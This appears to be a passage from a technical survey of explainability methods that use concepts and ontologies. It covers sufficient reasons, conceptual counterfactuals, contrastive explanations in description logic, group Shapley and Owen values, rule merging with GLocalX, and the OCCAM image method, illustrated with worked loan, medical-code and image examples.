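For text, much of the newer work uses language models to make better copies, including *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) and *LIME-LLM* (2026). *LIME-LLM* has a language model fill the gaps so that each copy remains a fluent sentence. The paper describes the choice of copies as a central bottleneck for this kind of explanation. It reports beating LIME by 34% to 135% on ROC-AUC, a ranking measure on which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. If these percentages are relative to LIME's own score, a 135% improvement is possible only if LIME scored below 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The largest gains may therefore be due more to LIME's failure on a particular test than to the strength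 of the new method.

A language model can identify related words without anyone having to write an ontology. But it does not list the concepts it varied, and its choices are as hard to inspect as the model being explained. With an ontology, a user can at least look up why two words or codes were removed together.

ConceptX, the method in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025), uses a knowledge graph to explain the answers of language models. It matches the content words of a prompt to ConceptNet, a general graph with over 8 million nodes, and favours words with many links there. It then compares the answers the model gives to versions of the prompt with and without each word, a procedure related to the Shapley values discussed later. ConceptX doesn't use the graph to group related words, so if a prompt contains both "doctor" and "physician", it varies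 them separately, and each may seem less important than the idea they share.

Replacing a term is an alternative to deleting it. Panigutti and colleagues considered this for diagnosis codes but chose masking, to keep noise out of the tree's training data. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) uses replacement to test how robust classifiers of medical articles are. Substituting synonyms lowered the classifiers' F1 scores, though less than substituting other concepts did. A builder could use the same check before explaining a text model in terms of concepts. If the output changes when "physician" replaces "doctor", the model is responding to the word itself, and an explanation that names only the concept would not show this.

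## Explaining one prediction by sufficient reasons and by the smallest change of concepts

LIME and Doctor XAI fit a simple model to a sample of altered cases, so their explanations may fail for cases outside the sample. Logical methods are designed to give explanations that are guaranteed to hold. A *sufficient reason*, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of conditions that fixes the model's output whatever the other features are. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) gives the example of a model that admitted a student named Susan. One sufficient reason is that she passed the entrance exam and has high grades, because the model admits everyone who meets both conditions. A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have to change about a case for the model to give another output.

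### Concepts that guarantee an output

Papi and colleagues state sufficient reasons in the vocabulary of an ontology, which they connect to the features through mapping assertions. A query q explains the output of a model γ for a case i if two conditions hold:

1. i is one of the certain answers of q.
2. γ(j) = γ(i) for every certain answer j of q.

This resembles the test for a correct rule in Liartis and colleagues' method, but here the certain answers come from all possible inputs instead of a set of annotated examples. An explanation is "best" if no other explanation in the same query language covers all of its certain answers and more.

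For example, an invented loan model has three features: an income band (0, 1 or 2), whether the applicant has a job, and whether they have ever defaulted on a loan. These give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible applicants. The model rejects anyone who is in band 0 or has defaulted, which is 8 of the 12. The mapping links band 0 to LowIncome, a default to HasDefaulted and having no job to Unemployed. The ontology has two rules, LowIncome ⊑ FinanciallyFragile and HasDefaulted ⊑ FinanciallyFragile.

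| Query | Certain answers | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowIncome and Unemployed | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| LowIncome | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| HasDefaulted | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| FinanciallyFragile | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Unemployed | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Marek is in band 0, has no job and has never defaulted. "Unemployed" is true of him but does not explain his rejection, because the model accepts two unemployed applicants who have never defaulted, one in band 1 and one in band 2. "LowIncome" does explain it, because the model rejects all four applicants with a low income. The best explanation is "FinanciallyFragile", which covers those four and four more. This local explanation is also a global one, because the model rejects all the financially fragile applicants and no others.

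An auditor would probably find "FinanciallyFragile" more useful, but "LowIncome" would help Marek more because it tells him what the problem is. Like Trepan Reloaded, the definition prefers general concepts, and its results depend just as much on how the builder arranges the ontology. If the builder also puts "Unemployed" under "FinanciallyFragile", that concept covers ten applicants, two of whom the model accepts. It is then no longer a sufficient reason, and "LowIncome" becomes the best explanation for Marek.

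In Papi and colleagues' film example, the queries "PubliclyAcclaimed and BMovie", "CriticallyAcclaimed and BMovie", and "CultMovie and BMovie" each explain why the classifier recommends the low-budget film with two ratings of 10. Only the last is best. One rating of 10 is enough to make a film a CultMovie and guarantees an average of at least 5, even if the other rating is 0. "CultMovie" alone would fail because it includes films with famous actors, which the classifier does not recommend.

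### The cost of checking a reason

Papi and colleagues' results on explanations depend on the limits on features and ontologies described earlier. They also require the model to be a formula over the features and the explanation to be a conjunctive query, which cannot contain "or". In the loan example, "LowIncome or HasDefaulted" therefore cannot be an explanation unless someone has added a concept like FinanciallyFragile.

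Even with these restrictions, checking whether a query explains a case is coNP-complete. A single counterexample refutes a proposed explanation and is quick to verify. But no known method always confirms a correct explanation quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Trying every input is easy for 12 applicants, but 50 yes-or-no features give about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ inputs, which would take about 36 years to test at a million per second.

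Programs that solve logical formulas can often avoid trying every input, but they need the model's formula as well as its outputs. A bank could use them on a small decision tree but would struggle to use them on a large neural network.

Finding the best explanation takes more work. Papi and colleagues' algorithm, which they call naive, lists every concept that the mapping and the ontology imply for the case. It then tries all combinations of these concepts, keeps the ones that explain the output and discards those that cover less than another. A case with ten concepts has 1,023 combinations, and each requires the check described above. Papi and colleagues give no running times. In the later research plan, Papi describes the work as early and intends to study other definitions of an explanation.

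### Leaving out impossible inputs

A sufficient reason has to hold for every possible input, but some combinations of feature values never occur. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) uses domain rules to exclude these combinations, which can make the reasons shorter. The paper works with features instead of concepts, but many of its rules could come from an ontology.

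Their example is a company that uses a model to choose graduates for job interviews. The features are whether a student took Logic, Knowledge Representation, Probability and Artificial Intelligence (AI). The model selects a student who took only Probability and AI. If we ignore the university's rules, the only sufficient reason is

took Probability, took AI, did not take Logic.

But students must take Probability before AI, so nobody has AI without Probability. With this rule, the reason becomes

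took AI, did not take Logic.

The odd condition about Logic must stay in the reason, because the model rejects students who took Logic, Probability and AI but not Knowledge Representation. If this student also took Logic, the model would deny them the interview. A developer who sees this reason should investigate why taking Logic would lead to a rejection.

Gorji and Rubin apply the rules by treating impossible inputs as if the model gave them the same output as the case being explained. If κ is the formula for the rules and φ is the formula for this output, they look for reasons for κ → φ, which existing software can find without changes. Using κ ∧ φ instead would count every impossible input as a counterexample, which gives the longest reasons. For one patient in their study of head injuries, κ ∧ φ produced a reason that included every variable.

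Gorji and Rubin prove that for every reason found without the rules, there is a reason with the rules that is no longer. Adding rules can still increase the number of reasons. For one tic-tac-toe board, a decision tree's output had 8 sufficient reasons without rules, 11 with the rule that no square contains both X and O, and 46 with the rules for taking turns.

Short reasons can also be harder to follow. In one of the 46, X has won because the bottom-right square contains an O and three particular squares are empty. This reason mentions no X, and a reader has to know how many moves each player can have made to see why it holds. Anyone who uses an ontology to shorten reasons should therefore let users see the rules that allowed the shortening.

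### Removing redundant reasons

Domain rules can also add unnecessary reasons. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) describes a classifier that outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant, in a domain where only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "is a woman" and "is pregnant" are both sufficient reasons, but the second is redundant because the first already covers every pregnant person.

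Another of their examples is more misleading. The paper gives the features no meaning, but suppose that a model accepts everyone without a mortgage and that only homeowners have mortgages. Then "does not own a home" is a sufficient reason for accepting a tenant, even though the model never uses home ownership.

Cooper and Amgoud therefore keep a reason only if no other sufficient reason covers the same possible inputs and more. "Has no mortgage" also covers homeowners who have paid off their loans, so it replaces "does not own a home". This can sharply reduce the number of reasons. In one of their constructions, the model uses a single feature, and a rule makes this feature true exactly when at least about half of the others are. With 21 features, a case where all are true has 184,757 minimal reasons, and their method keeps only the one that the model uses.

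The method does not always identify the feature that the model uses. If two features always have the same value, reasons based on either cover the same inputs, and the strictest version picks one arbitrarily.

Cooper and Amgoud's method can also discard the shortest reason. For the patient with the head injury, Gorji and Rubin found two reasons. One has three conditions, including that the patient is in age group 1. The other has four conditions, including that the patient is in neither age group 6 nor age group 7, but it covers more patients. Cooper and Amgoud's method would drop the shorter reason, whereas Gorji and Rubin return both because they see no general grounds for preferring either. For a single patient, the shorter reason is probably easier to understand, while an auditor may prefer the one with wider coverage.

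Testing whether a reason is sufficient is coNP-complete, but testing whether it also has maximum coverage is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder. Roughly, for every other candidate reason, one has to find an input that rules it out.

Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to check reasons only against a sample of m inputs. Finding a reason with maximum coverage in the sample takes on the order of m²n² time for n features, using only the model's outputs. But the guarantee covers only the sample, and two reasons can contradict each other. Suppose a classifier separates mammals from other animals. The reason for a mouse is that it feeds its young with milk, and the reason for an eagle is that it lays eggs. Both reasons hold in a sample without a platypus, which lays eggs and feeds its young with milk. Domain rules can't prevent this contradiction because the platypus is a possible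 input that is missing from the sample.

### Counterfactuals as edits of concepts

Sufficient reasons show what a counterfactual has to change. An applicant who has a low income and has defaulted has two reasons for rejection, and the model will accept that applicant only if both disappear. Marek has to change only his income band. The "best" explanation, "FinanciallyFragile", is the same for both applicants, so neither would learn from it what has to change.

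Many methods choose the counterfactual closest to the original case. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), some minimise the number of features that change, while others allow more changes as long as the overall distance stays small. One such distance is the Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences over all features.

For photographs, the counterfactual that changes the pixels least is often useless, because a tiny change to many pixels can alter a network's output while the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers call such an altered picture an adversarial example. *Choose your Data Wisely* (Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures the size of a change by how much it alters what the picture shows. *Structure Your Data* (2024) does the same, and cites a proof by Browne and Swift that meaning distinguishes counterfactuals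 from adversarial examples.

Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues (2022) had proposed such a method in *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*. It needs an explanation dataset like the one Liartis and colleagues use for their rules. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Describe each example by the concepts it contains.
2. Set a price for each edit. Replacing one concept with another costs the distance between them in a hierarchy such as WordNet. Adding or removing a concept also has a price.
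3. Among the examples that the model puts in the desired class, find the one that is cheapest to reach from the original.
4. Show the user the edits that lead there.

Consider a photograph of a bed, a lamp and a cat that a model classifies as a bedroom. (The example is invented.) What would make it a living room? In a small hierarchy, Thing has the children Furniture, Animal and Device. Bed is directly under Furniture, while Sofa is under Seat, which is under Furniture. Cat is under Animal, and Lamp and Television are under Device. Going from Bed to Sofa takes one step up and two down, so this replacement costs 3. Let adding or removing a concept cost its distance from Thing. Three other photographs, all of which the model classifies as living rooms, then have these prices:

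| Contents of the photograph | Cheapest edits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| sofa, lamp, cat | bed → sofa | 3 |
| bed, lamp, television | cat → television | 4 |
| sofa, television | bed → sofa, lamp → television, remove cat | 7 |

The explanation is that the model would have chosen "living room" if the photograph had shown a sofa instead of a bed. Without the hierarchy, the first two rows would tie because each makes one replacement.

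A user will find the change from bed to sofa sensible, but a developer may learn more from the second row, where the model calls a room with a bed a living room, perhaps because it relies on the television. Ranking edits by how close the concepts are in meaning favours changes that people find natural, so a developer looking for faults should also see some of the lower-ranked edits.

The photograph with the sofa is a separate picture, so it may also differ from the original in lighting, camera angle or unlisted objects, and any of these could be the real cause of the different output. A stronger test is to edit the original photograph and run the model on it again. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) does this with an existing image-editing model, which makes the concept edits one at a time. The paper tests convolutional networks, vision transformers and large vision-language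 models, and reports a gap between human reasoning and the behaviour of these classifiers, supported by an evaluation with people. So an edit that looks natural may not be the one that matters to the model. An image editor can also change more than the requested object, so the edited pictures need checking.

Filandrianos and colleagues combine many local counterfactuals to estimate a global one. If the smallest change that turns bedrooms into living rooms usually includes adding a television, a developer has evidence about the whole class. In experiments they call preliminary, they tried the method on CLEVR-Hans3, the pictures with planted biases, and on COCO, which contains everyday photographs.

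### Contrasting two individuals in an ontology

Rejected applicants often compare themselves with successful ones. Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Tell the Difference?*, study questions of the form "Why is *a* an instance of *C*, but *b* is not?" for description logic. These questions concern what follows from an ontology, not what a machine-learning model computes.

In their example, Alice gets a job interview and Bob does not. The ontology has three rules:

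- Someone who is qualified and has published in a journal gets an interview.
- Someone who leads a group or has funding is qualified.
- A postdoc (a researcher on a temporary contract after a doctorate) cannot lead a group.

Alice leads a group, has funding and has published in the journal AIJ. Bob is a postdoc who has published at AAAI, which the ontology does not list as a journal. If we explain the two results separately, we might say that Alice got an interview because she published in a journal and leads a group, and that Bob would have got one if AAAI were a journal and he had funding. These explanations are hard to compare because Alice's mentions leadership and Bob's mentions funding.

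A contrastive explanation uses the same pattern for both people, with variables in place of names. It has three parts:

- **Commonality:** publishedAt(x, y), which is true of both Alice and Bob.
- **Difference:** Journal(y) and hasFunding(x, z), which are true for Alice but not known for Bob.
- **Conflict:** known facts that would have to go before the missing facts could be true of Bob. Here there are none.

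The pattern has to imply that Alice gets an interview when it is filled in with her details, and that Bob gets one when it is filled in with his. If funding did not make people qualified, Bob would need to lead a group, and the conflict would be that he is a postdoc.

An explanation can also use facts that a reasoner has derived. Suppose every professor is qualified, and every qualified nominee gets a job offer. Alice is recorded as a professor and a nominee, and Bob only as qualified. The recorded facts alone suggest that Alice gets an offer and Bob doesn't because she is a professor and a nominee. But the reasoner can derive that Alice is also qualified, so the nomination alone explains the difference. The second explanation is better because Bob did not need to be a professor to get an offer.

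For a description logic slightly richer than EL, finding an explanation whose difference contains nothing unnecessary takes polynomial time. Minimizing the conflict is much harder, because the explanation may need exponentially many new individuals. Koopmann and colleagues tested the easier task on randomly generated questions about 81 knowledge bases. Their program answered about 35 of 50 questions per knowledge base within the ten-minute limit. The difference contained fewer than 1.5 facts on average, partly because many of the knowledge bases were simple. Explanations took an average of 2.8 seconds for the simpler logic and 8.8 seconds for the richer one.

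Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanations*, use a simpler procedure. They find one justification for Alice's result, replace her name with Bob's and see which facts are missing. On 41 knowledge bases, this took 0.39 seconds on average, with one missing fact per explanation, and 4% of the explanations conflicted with known facts. The two sets of tests differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

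The faster procedure's result depends on which justification it finds. If it starts from Alice's leadership, the resulting explanation requires Bob to lead her group, which conflicts with his being a postdoc, although funding would have been enough. The procedure also replaces only Alice's name, so its explanation would include that Bob has not published in AIJ, even though a publication in any journal would be enough.

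Mahmood and colleagues also define explanations that contrast two concepts for the same person, such as why Bob counts as a theorist and not as an AI expert. Finding the smallest explanation of this kind is NP-complete even in EL, and their program does not cover it. Neither group tested its explanations with users.

These methods apply to a machine-learning model only once its output is stated as a fact in the ontology, such as Rejected(marek). The only justification for that fact is the fact itself, so to explain the rejection the builder also needs rules that lead to Rejected, for example from a surrogate or a class expression learned from the model's outputs. Mahmood and colleagues introduce their hiring example as the decision of a classification model, but their ontology contains a handwritten hiring rule, so the explanation describes that rule.

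The loan model has such a rule, because checking all 12 possible applicants showed that FinanciallyFragile ⊑ Rejected is always true. If Marek asks why the model rejected him but accepted an unemployed applicant in band 1 without a default, the difference is LowIncome(x). If the rule came from an imperfect surrogate, the same reasoning could produce a difference that has nothing to do with the model's decision.

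## Grouping feature importance by concept and moving from single predictions to the whole model

A sufficient reason lists conditions that guarantee an output but does not measure how much each condition contributes. A doctor looking at a patient with dozens of diagnosis codes may want such a measure, preferably for a whole concept like diabetes. The usual measure is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee applied it to machine-learning predictions in a method called SHAP.

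### Shapley values

The features are the players, and v(S) is the output we expect from the model if we know only the features in the set S. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, state the value of feature j, where 𝓜 is the set of all M features, as

φⱼ = Σ_{S ⊆ 𝓜∖{j}} [|S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)).

To find the value of feature j, we add the features one at a time in every possible order and average the change in the model's output when we add j. The values of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output and v(∅), its average output.

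Suppose a patient has two diabetes codes, D₁ and D₂, and one kidney code, K. The model outputs 1 if a record contains the kidney code and at least one diabetes code, and 0 otherwise. To keep the example simple, let v(S) be the output for a record with only the codes in S, so that v(∅) is 0. There are six orders:

| Order | Code that changes the output from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| K, D₁, D₂ | D₁ |
| K, D₂, D₁ | D₂ |
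| D₁, K, D₂ | K |
| D₁, D₂, K | K |
| D₂, K, D₁ | K |
| D₂, D₁, K | K |

The kidney code therefore has a value of 2/3, and each diabetes code has 1/6.

The choice of v affects what the values mean. Jullum and colleagues use the expected output given the known features, which accounts for correlations. A feature that the model does not use can then get a value above zero because it is correlated with one that the model does use. Other versions fill in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which avoids this problem but, as with LIME, can produce combinations of feature values that no real patient could have.

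### A concept as a sum or as a single player

Adding up the values of its codes gives diabetes an importance of 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 for this prediction. If we instead treat diabetes as one player, it and the kidney code can join in only two orders. Whichever joins second changes the output, so each gets 1/2.

The difference comes from the last product in the model's formula, K·D₁ + K·D₂ − K·D₁·D₂, where each variable is 1 if the code is present and 0 if it is absent. Shapley values divide each product equally among its players. Each of the first two products gives diabetes 1/2 under both methods. The last product subtracts 1/3 for each diabetes code, or 2/3 in all, when the codes are separate players, but only 1/2 when diabetes is a single player.

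The sum also depends on how finely the coding system divides a disease. If the patient had nine diabetes codes, any of which was enough, their values would add up to only 1/10. Diabetes as a single player would still get 1/2. The single-player value is therefore the better measure of how much diabetes contributes compared with kidney disease. The sum measures the total credit the individual codes get when each is a separate player.

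Jullum and colleagues call the single-player version groupShapley. It uses the formula above with groups in place of features. It also takes much less computation, because the number of terms falls from 2ᴹ⁻¹ for M features to 2ᴳ⁻¹ for G groups. With 50 features in five groups, this is about 3.5 × 10¹³ times fewer terms.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the groups are statistically independent and the model is a sum of parts that each use only one group. Real models rarely meet these conditions. In simulations with ten features, the methods disagreed more for linear models as the correlation between groups increased. For a non-linear model with interactions between groups, the methods disagreed greatly even when all the features were independent.

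This last result is hard to reconcile with the formula. Each term of their model involved at most two features, and both methods divide such a term the same way when the features are independent. The methods can differ only if a term has at least three features, such as K·D₁·D₂. The disagreement may come from estimating each expected output from 1,000 random samples, or from an error in the code.

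Jullum and colleagues also applied groupShapley to a model that predicts car insurance claims. They sorted the features into personal information, track record and car information. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the predicted probability, while his track record and, to some extent, his car raised it. The grouped explanation is easy to read, but the customer can't tell from it which of the 13 personal features mattered.

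### Dividing a concept's share among its features

Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, provide this detail without changing the total for the group. They use only the orders in which the members of each group join directly after one another. In the example, four orders remain:

- K, D₁, D₂
- K, D₂, D₁
- D₁, D₂, K
- D₂, D₁, K

Each diabetes code changes the output in one of the four orderings, and the kidney code changes it in two. The Owen values are therefore 1/4 for each diabetes code and 1/2 for the kidney code.

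*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such measures for explanation, gives the formula for feature i in group k, one of m groups:

ωᵢ = Σ_R Σ_T [r!(m − 1 − r)! / m!] · [t!(sₖ − 1 − t)! / sₖ!] · (v(Q_R ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q_R ∪ T)).

Here R is a set of r groups other than k, Q_R contains all their features, T is a set of t members of group k other than i, and sₖ is the size of group k. Each of the other groups joins as a whole, while the members of i's own group join one at a time.

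The results for one patient are:

| | D₁ | D₂ | Diabetes | K | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, then added up | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | How much does each code contribute among all codes? |
| Group Shapley | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much does each concept contribute among the concepts? |
| Owen | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much of its concept's share belongs to each code? |

Owen values suit an interface in which a user clicks on a concept to see its codes, because the codes' values always sum to the concept's value. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses Owen values for this reason when dividing an event's importance among its features.

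An ontology usually has more than two levels. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) mentions the Winter value, a version of the Shapley value for nested groups that machine-learning researchers had not yet adopted. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends Owen values to several levels, from large regions of an image down to single pixels.

None of these values measures how the output would change if one code were removed. D₁ has an Owen value of 1/4, but deleting it from the record does not change the output, because D₂ is enough to produce the same result. A user who wants to know what would change the output needs a counterfactual.

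### What a real hierarchy adds

Group Shapley and Owen values require every feature to belong to exactly one group, but many concepts in SNOMED CT have several parents. Diabetic kidney disease, for example, is both a complication of diabetes and a kidney disease. Suppose its code has an importance value of 0.4, another diabetes code has 0.1 and another kidney code has 0.2. The sum is 0.5 for diabetes and 0.6 for kidney disease. Both sums are correct, but together they make 1.1, while the three codes add up to 0.7, because diabetic kidney disease is counted twice.

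To calculate the value of a common ancestor, such as Disease, a program should therefore add up the values of the distinct codes below it, not the totals of its children. For group Shapley values, the builder can make diabetic kidney disease its own group. The builder can also split its value equally between its parents, but then the importance of diabetes changes whenever someone adds a third parent to diabetic kidney disease.

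Opposite effects can cancel within a concept. If one heart code raises the predicted risk by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the sum for heart disease is 0, even though both codes affect the prediction. Treating the concept as one player doesn't prevent this. In an example from Jullum and colleagues, a customer drives 42 miles to work, which probably makes a claim more likely, but her personal information, including the commute, lowers the prediction as a whole. A display can show a concept's positive and negative contributions separately.

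Adding up absolute values prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, but it favours large groups. Two hundred irrelevant codes with random values of about 0.002 in size add up to 0.4, twice as much as a single decisive code with 0.2. Dividing by the number of codes instead penalises large groups, since the same decisive code in a group of 200 would add only 0.001 to the average. It is fairer to compare a concept's total with the totals of random groups of the same size. If the concept's total is no higher, the number of codes it contains may be the only reason for its rank.

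### Uses on diagnosis codes and virus genes

Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, use a hierarchy to decide how detailed a global explanation should be. They do not calculate Shapley values. Instead, they erase a feature or a whole group from held-back cases and test whether the model's predictions become less accurate. Their main example is a neural network that predicts whether an asthma patient will have a serious attack within 90 days. It learned from the records of 28,101 patients. They tested the ICD-9 hierarchy from the top down:

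1. Erase all diagnoses and test whether the error increases.
2. If it does, test each branch below, with a correction for the number of tests.
3. Continue below every branch that passes, and skip everything below the others.
4. Report the lowest nodes that pass, which Lee and colleagues call outer nodes.

If esophagitis as a group passes but none of its codes does, the explanation lists esophagitis. Of 8,740 codes and groups, 3,179 passed and 2,120 were outer nodes. Only 159 of the outer nodes were groups, so the hierarchy did little to shorten the list. With so much data, even a small effect can pass the test. Lee and colleagues therefore also looked at effect sizes, which were larger for respiratory diseases, mental disorders and metabolic diseases.

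They applied the same method to models that predict the severity of eye disease from the genes of a herpes virus, using 65 virus strains. They grouped neighbouring stretches of the virus's genome. For inflammation of the eyelid, 40 of the 1,093 single stretches and groups remained as outer nodes, and six of the 40 were groups. A group is useful here because it marks a region that matters even though the data cannot show which part is responsible.

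The top-down search assumes that a group matters whenever one of its members does. If one code improves the predictions and a related code makes them worse, erasing both may leave the error unchanged, and the program would never test either one separately. The method also requires a tree, and Lee and colleagues leave hierarchies in which a node can have several parents to future work.

A builder can also group features for SHAP without retraining the model, as *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) does for hospital data under the name "feature packing". In 2026, *xMICD* compared SHAP results for different ways of representing diagnoses. The results were easier to survey with clinical groups than with raw ICD codes, which scattered the importance over many rare codes. The most important groups stayed broadly the same when a diagnosis could belong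 partly to several related groups, though some changed rank. The models were trained on different inputs, so a change of rank may reflect a difference between the models.

### What an average over cases hides

The simplest way to get from single predictions to the whole model is to calculate each feature's importance for many cases and take the average. *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) includes a ranking of features by mean absolute importance for a model that predicts the survival of lung cancer patients.

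Suppose a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within a month. For patients with an earlier blood clot, taking a blood thinner lowers the prediction. For patients with an earlier bleed, it raises it. The numbers are invented:

| Patients | Number | Average importance | Average absolute importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier clot | 500 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Earlier bleed | 500 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
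| All | 1,000 | 0 | 0.2 |

The plain average suggests that the model ignores blood thinners. The average of the absolute values shows that they matter, but not that they have opposite effects in the two groups. With an ontology that contains both conditions, an analyst can calculate the average for each group and see the difference.

A concept's importance also depends on whether its codes' values are added before or after taking absolute values and averaging across patients. If a concept contains two codes with values of +0.3 and −0.3 for every patient, adding them first and then averaging the absolute values gives 0. Averaging the absolute values of each code first and then adding them gives 0.6. A report of "mean absolute importance" for a concept should therefore state the order of calculation.

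If nobody knows which groups to compare, a program can look for them. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes SpRAy, which clusters the local explanations of many images to find distinct patterns of behaviour. The clusters have no names, but a builder could use each one as the positive examples for a class expression learner, which might return a description such as "patients with an earlier bleed". *GLEAMS* (2024) divides the space of possible inputs into rectangular cells and fits a linear model in each. It uses the coefficients of these models both to explain single predictions within a cell and to calculate global importance.

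### Merging local rules

Averages of feature importance do not show how features work together. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, criticise such results as just "a set of numbers" that can't replace the model. Their method starts with one local rule for each of many cases, such as "if the applicant is unemployed and at least 25, refuse", and merges these into a short list for the whole model:

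1. Measure the similarity of two rule sets by the share of cases they have in common: |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the cases that each set covers. At the start, each set contains one rule.
2. Merge the most similar pair, using a batch of 128 cases. Where two rules have the same outcome, *join* them into a more general one. Where they conflict, *cut* back the rule with lower fidelity.
3. Keep the merged set if it gives a better balance of fidelity and rule length. Otherwise, try the next pair.
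4. Stop when no merge helps, and discard the rules with the lowest fidelity.

A join of two rules widens the conditions on features that appear in both and drops the rest. For example, joining "aged at least 50 and an office clerk" with "aged at least 40 and asking for more than 5,000", both with the outcome "refuse", gives "aged at least 40" with the same outcome. The new rule also covers a 45-year-old manager who asks for 3,000, whom neither original rule covered.

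GLocalX can cut too much from the weaker of two rules. In one of Setzu and colleagues' examples, the stronger rule rejects unemployed applicants who are at least 25 and ask for at least 10,000, while the weaker one accepts managers who are at least 20 and ask for more than 8,000. The cut limits the weaker rule to managers between 20 and 25 who ask for 8,000 to 10,000, so neither rule covers a 30-year-old manager who asks for 20,000. The cut was unnecessary, because nobody is both unemployed and a manager. GLocalX works with features and has no ontology, but an axiom that makes the two concepts disjoint would let a program detect that these rules never conflict. Setzu and colleagues mention alignment with expert knowledge as a possible extension.

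They compared GLocalX with a plain collection of all the local rules, and with decision trees of up to four levels trained directly on the model's outputs. The table gives the fidelity, with the number of rules in brackets:

| Data and model | GLocalX | All local rules | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, neural network | 91.2% (5) | 88.0% (6,838) | 90.8% (28) |
| Reoffending, neural network | 75.9% (3) | 62.7% (1,515) | 78.0% (30) |
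| Reoffending, random forest | 87.0% (6) | 65.8% (1,515) | 88.6% (30) |
| Tax fraud, random forest | 85.4% (26) | 79.4% (2,013) | 83.6% (28) |
| Credit, random forest | 78.6% (2) | 76.6% (210) | 79.6% (28) |

Merging the local rules clearly works better than collecting them, since they contradict each other outside the cases they came from. The small trees match the models about as well as GLocalX does, so going through local explanations brings no clear gain in fidelity, though it does give a shorter list. However, GLocalX assigns the more common outcome to cases that no rule covers, and these cases count towards its fidelity even though the list contains no reason for them.

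Setzu and colleagues give six rules for the random forest that predicts reoffending. Three are special cases of other listed rules with the same outcome, so a reader can ignore them unless rules conflict. The outcomes also seem to be reversed. One rule predicts that men under 45 with at least four earlier offences will *not* reoffend, while people covered by the "not reoffending" rules have an average of only 2.75 earlier offences. A reader with domain knowledge would question such a rule at once.

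### Building an ontology from experiments on images

The methods so far start with features or an existing hierarchy. OCCAM, a method for image classifiers that Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, introduced in May 2026, finds its own concepts. It tests them on single images and collects the results in an ontology. For one image, it does the following:

1. Ask a language model that accepts images, Gemma 3, to list the concepts in the picture, such as eye, beak, feathers and macaw.
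2. Mark the pixels of each concept with a segmentation program, and discard concepts that it can't find.
3. For each remaining concept, remove its pixels and let another program fill the gap to match the surroundings.
4. Run the classifier on the edited image and record how much its confidence in the original class falls.

If x is the image, ŷ the predicted class and x̃ₖ the image without concept k, the score is

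s(x, k) = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(x̃ₖ).

These scores come from changing the classifier's input, so they are better evidence about the classifier than rules over annotated examples, which match its outputs to a description.

Removing one concept at a time misses the importance of concepts that can replace each other, though. For the patient with two diabetes codes, this procedure would give each diabetes code a score of 0 and the kidney code a score of 1, because either diabetes code can replace the other. Similarly, a classifier may recognise a bird by its beak or its feathers, so removing only one may have little effect.

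Russo and colleagues tested the scores on 15,380 images per network. For ResNet50, removing a concept reduced the classifier's confidence by 47% on average, compared with 44% for CE-FAM, an earlier method that needs access to the network's internals. Removing the most influential concept in each image reduced it by 94%, compared with 84% for CE-FAM. They excluded only regions that covered at least 99% of an image, so a method that marks larger regions can get better results. They also report that the edited images, as a collection, closely resemble the originals, which makes it less likely that unnatural edits caused the drops. An individual edit may still have changed more than the concept.

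### From single images to questions about a class

OCCAM's ontology contains classes, images and concepts, along with one piece of evidence for each image-concept pair. The evidence includes the score, the marked region and the edited image. To explain a class, a program queries the ontology for each concept's average effect across all images in that class, and a language model turns the results into a report.

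For macaws, the report states that the classifier relies mainly on "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage", and much less on the beak or eyes. But removing "macaw" removes the whole bird, including its beak, so a large drop is almost certain. "Parrot", "avian" and "tropical bird" probably refer to the same pixels and repeat one result under several names. Removing the beak may have little effect because the beak is small or because the rest of the bird is enough to identify it.

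A domain hierarchy could help by grouping the names for the whole bird and separating them from the names for its parts. OCCAM's ontology mainly describes its own experiments and doesn't import such a hierarchy. Russo and colleagues ran a reasoner to check that the ontology was consistent, for example that each intervention was linked to an image and a concept, but their analyses mostly use the recorded facts.

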